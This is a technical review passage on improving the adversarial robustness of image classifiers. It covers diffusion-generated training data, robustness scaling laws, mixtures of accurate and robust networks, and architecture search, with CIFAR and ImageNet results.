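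Such photographs are not always available, and the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images have withdrawn it because it contained offensive pictures. Gowal and colleagues therefore replaced the photographs with generated images:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and a generative model on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Draw new images x from the generator and let the classifier assign each one a label ŷ.
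3. Train a new network adversarially on batches in which a share α of the images is real and the rest are generated.

The third step minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, \hat y)\Big]$$

The labels for generated data need not be perfect. Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10 reached 60.73% robust accuracy when the classifier that labelled the data was 95.68% accurate, and 58.15% when the classifier was only 74.47% accurate.

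The choice of generator mattered more. The table gives, for each generator, the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained with a million of its images. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much generated images differ from real ones in the features of a standard network, so lower is better.

| Generator | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| Normal distribution fitted to each class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
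| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 3.15 | 60.73% |

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. DDPM, a diffusion model, beat StyleGAN2 by 2.6 points despite a slightly worse FID (a measure of image quality), so FID is not a reliable way to compare different kinds of generator. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) had earlier compared three generators and found that only the DDPM images prevented robust overfitting.

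Even the blurry images from the fitted normal distributions seemed to help a little. Gowal and colleagues argue that a network with enough capacity needs only correct labels and some coverage of every kind of realistic image. Smaller networks need images that closely resemble real ones, because fitting unrealistic images would use up their limited capacity.

### Better diffusion models

Wang and colleagues replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model that can generate images of a requested class, so no classifier is needed to label them. To build a set of one million images, they generated five million, scored them with an ordinary WRN-28-10 and kept the top 20% in each class. They did not filter larger sets. Real images made up 30% of each batch with the one-million-image set and 20% with larger sets.

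These are the main CIFAR-10 results by architecture, with clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second:

| Extra images | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.32 / 54.44% | 85.29 / 57.14% |
| 500,000 photographs, Carmon and colleagues | 89.69 / 59.53% | not reported |
| Extra photographs, later training recipe | 89.48 / 62.76% | 91.10 / 65.87% |
| 1 million from DDPM | 85.97 / 60.73% | 86.94 / 63.58% |
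| 100 million from DDPM | 87.50 / 63.38% | 88.74 / 66.10% |
| 1 million from EDM | 91.12 / 63.35% | 91.98 / 65.54% |
| 20 million from EDM | 92.44 / 67.31% | not reported |
| 50 million from EDM | 92.27 / 67.17% | 93.25 / 70.69% |

The third row comes from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training*. Its result on WRN-28-10 is 3.2 points higher than that of Carmon and colleagues, which shows how much a newer training recipe can add with the same kind of data.

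DDPM images improved robustness much more than clean accuracy, while EDM images improved both. With a WRN-28-10, training on 1 million EDM images gave about the same robust accuracy as training on 100 million DDPM images, and clean accuracy was 3.6 points higher. Part of the difference in clean accuracy may come from the labels. When Wang and colleagues generated EDM images without requesting a class and labelled them afterwards, clean accuracy fell from 91.12% to 89.76% and robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.45%.

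Many rows also differ in training length. Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of the data by training a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs each time. Every epoch had 50,000 images, real and generated together, so the computation did not grow with the dataset.

| Generated images | Highest clean accuracy | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.55% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
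| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

A million generated images raised clean accuracy by 6.6 points and robust accuracy by 9.0, and eliminated robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gains beyond 500,000 images to the network's limited capacity. But 400 epochs use at most 16 million generated images, so the network was not trained on most of the 50-million-image set. Longer training helped when there was enough data. With 20 million generated images, increasing training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%, whereas without generated images, increasing it from 400 to 800 epochs lowered robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%.

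A robust network trained without extra images is 10.5 points less accurate than RobustBench's ordinary WRN-28-10. Adding 20 million images generated by EDM reduces the gap to 2.3 points, although the ordinary network was trained without generated images.

### Whether the generator adds outside information

On CIFAR-10, both the generator and the classifier that labels or filters its images learn only from the 50,000 training images, so the generated images add no information from other photographs. They also reflect the generator's built-in assumptions about how images vary, which let it fill in plausible cases between the training examples. Researchers have refined those assumptions over years, partly by measuring FID on CIFAR-10 itself, so the generator's design adds some outside knowledge.

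Generated images can improve robust accuracy about as much as extra real photographs. A WRN-70-16 trained with a million EDM-generated images reached 65.54% robust accuracy, compared with 65.87% with extra photographs.

On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the generator is sometimes trained on images from outside the dataset. A WRN-28-10 had 51.56% clean and 21.56% robust accuracy without generated data. Adding a million images from an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet raised these to 53.62% and 23.40%. With an EDM trained on all of ImageNet, they rose to 65.19% and 31.30%. About four-fifths of the total gain in robust accuracy therefore depended on training the generator on the larger dataset.

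Generated data helped much less on full ImageNet, where the training set is already large. Gowal and colleagues' ResNet-152 went from 44.44% to 45.30% robust accuracy with images from a DDPM trained on ImageNet, and its clean accuracy hardly changed.

Diffusion models can aid adversarial training through their internal features as well as the images they generate. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that adversarial training improved consistently across settings and datasets when the classifier also learned to align its internal features with those of a diffusion model.

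### Data compared with loss functions

New loss functions have improved accuracy only slightly beyond what generated data achieves. The best WRN-28-10 on RobustBench was trained with the loss from *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024) and 20 million generated images. It has 92.16% clean and 67.73% robust accuracy, compared with 92.44% and 67.31% for Wang and colleagues' TRADES network, which was trained with the same number of images. On CIFAR-100, with 50 million images, the newer loss raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points and robust accuracy by 0.35 points.

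Tuning the existing loss mostly trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy. With a million EDM-generated images, raising the TRADES weight β from 2 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 1.0 point and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. Raising β further improved neither. Adding the same images without changing the loss had improved both accuracies by more than six points.

### Scaling laws

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far more data and larger networks could raise robustness. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on CIFAR-10-like images from seven generator settings, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. For a network with N weights that sees D images, they fitted the test loss with

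$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E, \qquad B = 9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}, \qquad E = 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as it sees more images. E is a floor that neither can lower, though better images can. The loss is the TRADES loss at β = 5, and a straight-line fit converts it to accuracy under 40 steps of PGD:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

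For a network with 366 million weights, trained on 500 million images with an FID of 1.65, the three loss terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. The predicted accuracy is about 74%, and most of the remaining loss comes from the third term, the floor.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated the computation as 7,822 × N × D operations. Each training step with a ten-step attack takes about as much computation as 27 forward passes through the network, compared with three for ordinary training. Under the formula, the best way to use more computation is to increase N and D at nearly the same rate, so ten times the computation should allow about three times as many weights and images. When the images are poor, more of the computation should be used to enlarge the network.

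By this standard, Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 was too large for the number of images it was trained on. A WRN-82-8 with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 0.9 points higher than the WRN-70-16's, with less than a third of the weights. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula without networks this small trained on this much data, so the result tests the formula's recommendation outside the cases used to fit it.

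Their largest network, WRN-94-16, has 366 million weights, as in the example above. They took 100 million images from each of three generators, repeated some to train on 500 million in total, and added one real image for every seven generated ones. The network reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. By the formula for computation, the 3.0-point gain over the WRN-70-16 required about seven times as much computation.

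They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, some 700 million times what the WRN-94-16 used. The 90% assumes a perfect generator. With an FID of 1.65, the same formula gives a limit of about 84%. Another of their formulas fits the poor-quality images better. For a perfect generator it has a floor of 0.52, which corresponds to about 87% robust accuracy.

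All these limits lie far above the measured accuracies, so they depend on the fitted curves continuing unchanged. Label smoothing could also distort the floor. With the 0.1 smoothing used in training, no network can have a cross-entropy below 0.50 on the smoothed labels. If the test loss used smoothed labels too, we could learn little about robustness from a floor of 0.48. The constants also apply only to WideResNets. Wu, Song and colleagues' ViT-L/2 later reached 74.97% with fewer weights than the WRN-94-16.

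### When the attack changes what people see

To check the predicted limit, Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 perturbed test images on which AutoAttack defeated the WRN-94-16. The three people got about 64% right on average, roughly 25 points less than on the unperturbed versions. Assuming they would also have recognised every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole perturbed test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

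Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if at least two of the four raters, or one confident rater, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network predicted the same wrong class as most of the raters. For example, one perturbed horse looked like a dog. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

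The study is small, and its raters knew the project. The human figure is also an upper bound, because the attack searched for perturbations that would fool the network rather than the people. Even so, the result weakens the argument that a perfect classifier must exist because people cannot see these perturbations. At 8/255, an attack on a robust network can visibly change a 32 × 32 image.

This is compatible with the wide separation between classes that Yang and colleagues measured. A perturbed image of a horse can look like a dog and still be far, in pixel values, from every real photograph of a dog. A classifier based on pixel distance could label it "horse", and the benchmark would count that as correct even if most people saw a dog.

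## Combining an accurate network with a robust one

A robust network gets some ordinary images wrong that an ordinarily trained network gets right. Instead of improving one network until it does both jobs, a system can run two, an accurate network g and a robust network h, and average their class probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = (1-\alpha)\,g_i(x) + \alpha\,h_i(x)$$

gᵢ and hᵢ are the probabilities that the accurate network g and the robust network h assign to class i, and α is the weight on h. An attacker can make g almost certain of a wrong answer, so h has to outweigh g on attacked images, while g has to correct h's mistakes on ordinary ones.

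### How large a lead the robust network needs

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, derived the condition under which the mixture keeps h's answer. Suppose that h gives class y a probability at least m higher than any other class i. Then

$$p_y - p_i = (1-\alpha)(g_y - g_i) + \alpha(h_y - h_i) \;\ge\; -(1-\alpha) + \alpha m$$

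because the worst that g can do is give probability 1 to class i and 0 to class y. The mixture therefore keeps h's answer whenever

$$m \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

For α = 0.6, the required lead is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Suppose that on an attacked image h assigns probability 0.80 to "horse" and 0.10 to "dog", while g assigns probability 1 to "dog". The lead of h is 0.70, so the mixture still predicts "horse", with 0.48 against 0.46 for "dog". If h assigns 0.75 and 0.15 instead, its lead is only 0.60, and the mixture predicts "dog", with 0.49 against 0.45. The mixture can also correct an error by h on an unperturbed image. If h misclassifies a horse as a dog, with 0.50 for "dog" and 0.30 for "horse", and g assigns probability 1 to "horse", the mixture predicts "horse", with 0.58 against 0.30.

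The condition holds for any g and for attacks designed against the mixture. Without further assumptions about g, it cannot be weakened, and for α below ½ no lead is large enough. The argument requires averaging probabilities because raw class scores have no upper limit, so a g misclassifying an attacked input could outweigh h at any fixed α.

A guarantee requires the lead to hold for every permitted perturbation. If h's class probabilities have known Lipschitz constants, the mixture can also be certified, but with a smaller radius than h. With α = 0.6 and a lead of 0.9 on the unperturbed image, the lead can fall by only 0.23 before the guarantee fails, so the certified radius is about a quarter of h's. If h is adversarially trained, researchers can only estimate its lead, which they do by attacking it.

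Bai and colleagues measured these leads for two 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10. The robust network's median lead was 0.933 when it was right under AutoAttack and 0.378 when it was wrong on clean images. If α is between about 0.52 and 0.73, the required lead falls between these medians, so mixing can raise clean accuracy by more than it lowers robust accuracy. The ordinary network had the opposite pattern, with an average lead of 0.986 when AutoAttack caused it to misclassify an image.

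They also mixed two WRN-34-10 networks, one trained normally and one with TRADES at β = 6. At one constant α, the mixture had about 92.5% clean accuracy and 50% under 20-step PGD, well above the curve they got by training new networks at β = 0.1 and 0.3. This comparison isn't quite fair because the mixture has twice the weights. A later TRADES network of the same total size as the mixture did no better than the original, but it was trained with the smaller network's settings.

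### A third network that sets the weight

The best α varies from image to image. Usually, g is more accurate on ordinary images and h is more accurate on images perturbed to fool g. But g is also the better choice on images perturbed to fool only h, because those perturbations mostly don't transfer to g.

Adaptive smoothing therefore uses a third network to choose α for each image. Bai and colleagues proved that some function α(x) makes the mixture correct whenever either network is correct, provided that no perturbed image lies within the perturbation limit of two originals with different labels. Their construction sets α to 0 if g is correct and to 1 otherwise, so computing it requires knowing the correct label. Like Yang and colleagues' theorem on separated classes, the proof shows that a good function exists but not how to learn one.

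The mixing network is a modified 18-layer residual network that takes internal features from both g and h as input. Bai and colleagues froze g and h and trained the mixing network on clean and attacked images. Minimising the mixture's classification loss was not enough, because h resists most attacks on its training images and the mixing network would have had few examples of h failing. They added a second loss that directly teaches the mixing network which of the two to favour.

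This task is close to detecting attacks, and detectors have a poor record. Carlini and Wagner had shown that attacking a classifier and its detector together could reduce the detection rate of a similar design to nearly zero. The choice of training attack was indeed crucial in this experiment on CIFAR-100:

| Attack used to train the mixing network | Clean | 20-step PGD on the whole mixture | AutoAttack |
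|---|---|---|---|
| PGD without the mixing network's gradient | 83.99% | 30.59% | 23.54% |
| PGD on the whole mixture | 83.96% | 34.48% | 26.37% |
| APGD on the whole mixture | 80.90% | 38.92% | 32.94% |
| No mixing, h alone | 69.17% | 40.86% | 36.98% |

Even with the strongest training attack, the mixture lost 4.0 points of robust accuracy while gaining 11.7 points of clean accuracy. The trade-off was much worse on CIFAR-10 with the original TRADES network as h, where clean accuracy rose from 84.92% to 91.51% but robust accuracy fell from 53.09% to 42.78%.

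AutoAttack had access to the gradients of all three networks in these tests. Bai and colleagues also added an attack designed to lower α so that g determines the prediction. It reduced robust accuracy by only 0.12 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.14 on CIFAR-100, so the mixing network doesn't seem easy to attack after training on strong attacks.

### Reshaping the robust network's confidence

A mixing network is unnecessary if h's lead already separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) widened that separation without training anything.

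They first replaced g's probabilities with 1 for its top class and 0 for the others. This barely helps an attacker, because when g is fooled, its top probability is already close to 1. The mixture then gives h's answer if h's probability for its own top class exceeds its probability for g's top class by at least (1 − α)/α, and g's answer otherwise.

Next they transformed h's class scores. For each image, they rescaled the scores z to mean 0 and variance 1, which gives ẑ, and computed

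$$u = \mathrm{GELU}(\hat z + c), \qquad z' = s\,\mathrm{sgn}(u)\,|u|^p$$

With a negative c, GELU pushes all but the highest scores towards zero, and a power p above 1 stretches large scores more than small ones. With c = −2, p = 3 and s = 1, scores of 5 and 3 become 26.9 and 0.6, while scores of 3 and 2.5 become 0.6 and 0.04, so a lead of 2 grows to about 26 but a lead of 0.5 hardly changes. The order of the classes almost always stays the same, so h's own accuracy hardly changes.

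The remaining step is to choose s, p, c and α:

1. Attack h on about 1,000 images and store its scores on those it still gets right.
2. For each of 512 combinations of s, p and c, find the α at which 98.5% of these images keep the required lead (99% for ImageNet).
3. Pick the combination for which the fewest of h's mistakes on clean images reach that lead.

The attack took about an hour on one graphics processor for CIFAR-100, and the search took under ten seconds on a laptop. Accuracy was similar on images used in the search and on the rest of the test set. The chosen α was 0.986 for CIFAR-100 and 0.999 for CIFAR-10. These values give g little weight, but the transformation makes h's lead tiny when h is uncertain, and g determines the prediction whenever that lead is below 0.014 for CIFAR-100 or 0.001 for CIFAR-10.

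Replacing g's probabilities with ones and zeros removes its gradient, so ordinary AutoAttack would suffer from gradient masking. Bai and colleagues therefore computed perturbations on a smooth substitute and tested them on the real mixture. The substitute used g's original probabilities and mostly h's untransformed ones. Square Attack then found no further errors. When they left out the bypass around h's transformation, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 appeared to be 42.97% instead of 41.80%, and Square Attack found 12 more vulnerable images.

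The mixing condition provides a separate check on the result. If at least 98.5% of the images that h classifies correctly under attack keep the required lead, the mixture should retain about 98.5% of h's robust accuracy, whatever g outputs. It retained 98.1% on CIFAR-10 and 98.0% on CIFAR-100. This agreement makes the result more credible than the gains first reported for MeanSparse, though a stronger attack on h could still reveal smaller leads.

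### Accuracy and size

The table lists each mixture below the robust network it uses. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ limits, using the adapted version of the attack for MixedNUTS. Multiplications and additions are counted separately, so the operation counts are about twice those given earlier for the same networks.

| Dataset | Network | Clean | Robust | Weights | Operations per image |
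|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 267 million | 78 billion |
| CIFAR-10 | with adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% | 567 million | 117 billion |
| CIFAR-10 | RaWRN-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 267 million | 121 billion |
| CIFAR-10 | with MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | 500 million | 151 billion |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 267 million | 78 billion |
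| CIFAR-100 | with adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% | 567 million | 117 billion |
| CIFAR-100 | with MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% | 500 million | 108 billion |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% | 198 million | 68 billion |
| ImageNet | with MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% | 395 million | 137 billion |

CIFAR-100 allows the best comparison because both methods used the same g and h there. Adaptive smoothing gained 10.0 points of clean accuracy and lost 4.0 of robust accuracy, while MixedNUTS gained 7.9 and lost 0.9. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS matched adaptive smoothing's clean accuracy and was 1.7 points more robust, though 0.4 points of that lead came from starting with a more robust network.

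Most of the extra size comes from g, a ResNet-152 with 232 million weights on the CIFAR datasets. The mixing network adds another 68 million. MixedNUTS adds only four numbers, but running both networks increases computation by 25% on CIFAR-10, 39% on CIFAR-100 and 101% on ImageNet.

### One network with a switch

A system can also offer several balances between the two accuracies without storing two networks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, trained a single network on the loss

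$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

and gave it λ as an extra input. Each training image comes with its own randomly drawn λ, which both weights the loss and adjusts the network. After every normalisation layer, two small networks convert λ into a scale and a shift for each channel. At test time, the user sets λ near 0 for clean accuracy or near 1 for robustness. An attacker who controls only the image cannot change this setting.

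The first version did much worse than networks trained separately for each λ. To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained separate 34-layer networks at different λ and compared the channel means and variances in the last normalisation layer. These statistics largely overlapped for all the non-zero values of λ, but those for λ = 0 differed clearly even from those for λ = 0.1. They therefore used split normalisation, with one set of normalisation layers for λ = 0 and another for every other value. They report that the resulting network performs about as well as separately trained ones, and sometimes better. This method saves a great deal of training, but it mostly provides different points on the existing trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

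An extended version, OATS, also lets the user choose the network's width. At half width, the network uses the first half of the channels in every layer. Tareen, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *SOLAR*, argued that the shared output layer limits this design because networks of different widths send it quite different features, so they gave each width its own output layer. With eight widths, the extra layers add less than 2% to the stored weights on CIFAR-10, and no computation for any one width.

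SOLAR raised clean accuracy by up to 4.7 points and robust accuracy by up to 7.7 points over OATS on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the largest gains were 1.8 and 1.3 points. SOLAR's smallest SVHN network, at 387 kilobytes, reached 94.01% clean accuracy and 53.08% robust accuracy, 0.6 and 1.6 points above OATS. These may be the network's best clean and robust results, each at a different value of λ.

The evidence for SOLAR's robustness is weak. Tareen and colleagues tested with seven steps of PGD, the same attack they used in training, and reported the best of several runs. Seven-step PGD is a much weaker test than AutoAttack, so the reported robust accuracies are probably too high. The gains over OATS might also shrink, especially since the largest are maxima over many widths and settings.

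### How much of the accuracy cost remains

Mixing improves on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness of the robust network it starts from. On CIFAR-100, the accurate network g has 91.38% clean accuracy and the robust network h has 75.22%, a gap of 16.2 points. MixedNUTS closes about half of this gap and adaptive smoothing about three-fifths. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the gaps are 5.2 and 7.3 points, MixedNUTS closes a little over a third. Part of the CIFAR gain comes from outside data, because g was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger set of photographs.

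A better single network can do as well as a mixture. On CIFAR-10, Wu, Song and colleagues' ViT-L/2 beats both mixtures in clean and robust accuracy, with far fewer weights. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is 0.6 points lower than that of MixedNUTS, but its robust accuracy is 2.3 points higher. It could also serve as h in a new mixture, though the mixture would have less clean accuracy to recover.

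None of these mixtures is more robust than its own h, which still loses clean accuracy in adversarial training. The mixture can recover that accuracy only where h has low confidence. If h misclassifies a clean image of a horse as a dog with high confidence, g cannot correct the error unless α is lowered. But lowering α also allows g, when an attack fools it, to override correct answers that h gives with the same confidence.

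## How architecture search is aimed at robustness

A mixture can only combine the strengths of its networks, so any further gain has to come from a better robust network. Yang and colleagues suggested finding one by architecture search, in which a program chooses the network's operations and connections.

*HERCULES*, a survey of the field by Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2026), divides a search method into three parts. The search space is the set of networks the method can choose from. Some spaces describe a whole network layer by layer, while others describe a small block of operations, called a cell, that the network repeats many times. The search strategy determines which candidates to try, for example by gradient descent or by an evolutionary algorithm that mutates good candidates. The performance estimate scores each candidate without training it fully.

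### The two-level problem

For robustness, the ideal search would solve

$$\min_{A}\; L^{\text{rob}}_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(A), A\big) \quad\text{where}\quad w^*(A) = \arg\min_{w}\; L^{\text{rob}}_{\text{train}}(w, A)$$

Here A is the architecture, w is its weights, and L^rob is the average loss under the worst permitted perturbations. The lower level trains one architecture adversarially. The upper level compares the trained networks on separate validation images, because robustness on the training images often fails to generalise.

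Nobody can solve this directly. Every weight update in the lower level includes an attack of several gradient steps. One search space described below contains 268 million cells. If adversarially training each candidate took a day, training all of them would take about 735,000 years, and training even 1,000 would take almost three years.

Search methods therefore replace w*(A) with weights that take less compute to obtain, such as shared weights or weights from ordinary training. The resulting estimates only need to put the candidates in the right order. If three networks would reach 48%, 50% and 52% robust accuracy after full training, estimates of 30%, 33% and 35% are good enough. Estimates of 50%, 49% and 51% are much closer to the true values but put the first two networks in the wrong order.

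### Sampling from a supernet

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, used a supernet, a large network that contains every candidate and lets them share weights. Their cell has two inputs and four nodes, and each node can take input from both cell inputs and all earlier nodes, which makes 14 possible connections. A connection can carry a separable convolution (a cheaper form of convolution), an unchanged copy of its input, both or neither. The cell therefore has 28 on/off switches, or about 268 million settings. The search has three steps:

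1. Train the supernet with seven-step PGD. For each batch, switch off some operations at random, attack the remaining sub-network and update its weights.
2. Draw 1,000 sub-networks at random, each with the supernet's weights.
3. Train each one adversarially for three more epochs, then measure its accuracy under PGD on validation images.

The third step takes 3,000 epochs in total, compared with 100,000 for training every sub-network from scratch for 100 epochs.

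The sub-networks averaged 50.3% robust accuracy, though many were far below that. Guo and colleagues took the best 300 and the worst 300 and trained a linear classifier to separate them based only on which operations were switched on. It classified 98.7% of these 600 networks correctly, and nearly all its weights were positive, so switching on almost any operation made a network more likely to be in the better group. They concluded that dense connections improve robustness.

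Density partly measures size, however, because each extra convolution adds weights and computation. Guo and colleagues grouped networks by their number of convolutions and found clear differences in robust accuracy between the groups. Among small and medium networks, those with a larger share of their convolutions between neighbouring nodes, rather than on longer connections, were more robust. Convolutions between neighbouring nodes form longer chains, so this fits the later finding that deep, narrow residual networks do well for their size.

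They then let every cell in the network be different, which made the search space far too large to sample in the same way. To discard poor candidates early, they measured how much an attack changed the relationship between each cell's input and output features. Across 50 sampled networks, those with larger changes in the deeper cells tended to have larger gaps between clean and robust accuracy. The filter is imperfect because a network with low clean accuracy can also have a small gap.

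The table compares the resulting networks, called RobNets, with hand-designed ones on CIFAR-10. All were adversarially trained with seven-step PGD. Guo and colleagues did not evaluate them with AutoAttack.

| Network | Weights | Clean | 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 78.38% | 45.10% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 million | 82.72% | 47.46% |
| RobNet-large | 6.9 million | 78.57% | 49.24% |
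| RobNet-free, with varying cells | 5.5 million | 82.79% | 52.57% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 86.43% | 46.90% |
| RobNet-large, enlarged | 33.4 million | 85.69% | 50.26% |

RobNet-free beats DenseNet-121, a hand-designed network with dense connections, by 5.1 points of robust accuracy, with fewer weights and the same clean accuracy. RobNet-large gains only 1.8 points and loses 4.2 points of clean accuracy. The baselines also seem poorly trained, since Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 82.52% clean accuracy and 48.51% even under AutoAttack.

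### Limiting the Lipschitz constant

Differentiable search turns the choice of operations into a problem for gradient descent. In DARTS, the best-known method of this kind, every connection initially computes a weighted mixture of all the candidate operations:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\, o(x)$$

If a connection has two candidates, a convolution with α = 1 and a copy with α = 0, the mixture is 73% convolution and 27% copy. The search alternates between updating the network's weights on one half of the training images and updating the architecture parameters α on the other half. At the end, it keeps the operation with the largest α on each connection and trains the resulting network from scratch.

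Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, added a Lipschitz constraint to this type of search. Their method, RACL, bounds the constant of the whole network by

$$\lambda \;\le\; C \prod_{\text{cells}} \prod_{j} \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij} \sum_{o} \alpha_{ij,o}\, \lambda_o$$

Here α is the weight of an operation, β is the weight of a connection from node i to node j, and λₒ is the Lipschitz constant of the operation. A copy or max pooling has a constant of 1, and a convolution's constant is its spectral norm. If a connection gives equal weight to a copy and a convolution with norm 3, it contributes a factor of 2. If it gives the copy a weight of 0.8 and the convolution 0.2, the factor is 1.4. Multiplying ten such factors gives 1,024 with the equal weights and about 29 with the unequal weights.

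RACL also treats the architecture weights as random variables and requires the bound, λ, to stay below a target with 90% probability. It gives the weights log-normal distributions because a product of log-normal variables is also log-normal. The mean of log λ must then lie at least 1.28 standard deviations below the logarithm of the target. Dong and colleagues replaced the standard deviation in this condition with the variance to make the optimisation easier. The search ran for 50 epochs without attacking any images.

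The bound is only weakly connected to the final network. It depends on the convolutions' spectral norms during the search, but the chosen network starts again with new weights, with no limit on their norms. The list of constants also leaves out batch normalisation, which can greatly amplify small changes.

After PGD training on CIFAR-10, RACL had 83.89% clean accuracy and 49.34% accuracy under 20-step PGD. A DARTS network of similar size had 83.75% and 44.91%. Dong and colleagues did not use AutoAttack either. Their figures for ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and two RobNets match those of Guo and colleagues exactly, so they probably copied the figures instead of training these networks themselves. RACL's 0.2-point lead over the medium-sized RobNet therefore probably compares networks trained in different laboratories.

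DSRNA (Hosseini, Yang and Xie, 2021) has a similar aim but scores architectures by a certified lower bound on robustness or by a bound on the Jacobian. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. A small perturbation δ changes the outputs by about Jδ, so a smaller J means a smaller change. The Jacobian measure is local, unlike RACL's global one, so it can favour a network that is smooth only near the images. It also depends on the candidates' weights during the search.

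### Penalising curvature

AdvRush looks for architectures whose loss is not strongly curved around each image. For a small perturbation δ,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the image changes. If two networks have the same loss and gradient at x, an attacker can raise the loss further in the one with greater curvature. For a CIFAR-10 image, H has 9.4 million entries, so Mok, Na and colleagues (2021), in *AdvRush*, compared two gradients instead of computing it. Their search chooses the architecture parameters by solving

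$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{\text{val}}(w, \alpha) + \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\big\|$$

The vector z points in the direction of an FGSM attack and is scaled to length 1, and h is 1.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this moves every value by about 7/255, so the penalty measures how much the gradient changes over nearly a full FGSM step. The search takes 60 epochs and applies the penalty only in the last ten. The network's weights are trained in the ordinary way throughout.

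Mok and colleagues then trained seven architectures with the same PGD recipe and tested them with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. P-DARTS is a later version of DARTS.

| Network | Designed for | Weights | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, PGD training | AutoAttack, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | accuracy, by hand | 11.2 million | 95.84% | 84.09% | 43.22% |
| DenseNet-121 | accuracy, by hand | 7.0 million | 95.97% | 85.95% | 47.46% |
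| DARTS | accuracy, by search | 3.3 million | 97.46% | 85.17% | 46.79% |
| P-DARTS | accuracy, by search | 3.4 million | 97.49% | 85.37% | 48.52% |
| RobNet-free | robustness, by search | 5.6 million | 96.40% | 85.00% | 48.56% |
| RACL | robustness, by search | 3.6 million | 96.76% | 84.63% | 47.64% |
| AdvRush | robustness, by search | 4.2 million | 97.58% | 87.30% | 50.05% |

AdvRush is 2.6 points more robust and 1.4 points more accurate than DenseNet-121, with 60% as many weights. The earlier methods have much smaller leads here than in their own papers. RobNet-free's lead over DenseNet-121 under 100-step PGD falls from 5.1 points to 1.2, and RACL's lead over DARTS under 20-step PGD falls from 4.4 to 0.2. P-DARTS, which was found without searching for robustness, is as robust as RobNet-free and more robust than RACL.

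Adversarial training lowers the clean accuracy of AdvRush by 10.3 points compared with ordinary training of the same architecture. The drop is 12.1 points for P-DARTS and 10.0 for DenseNet-121, which is hand-designed. AdvRush still has the best clean accuracy after adversarial training.

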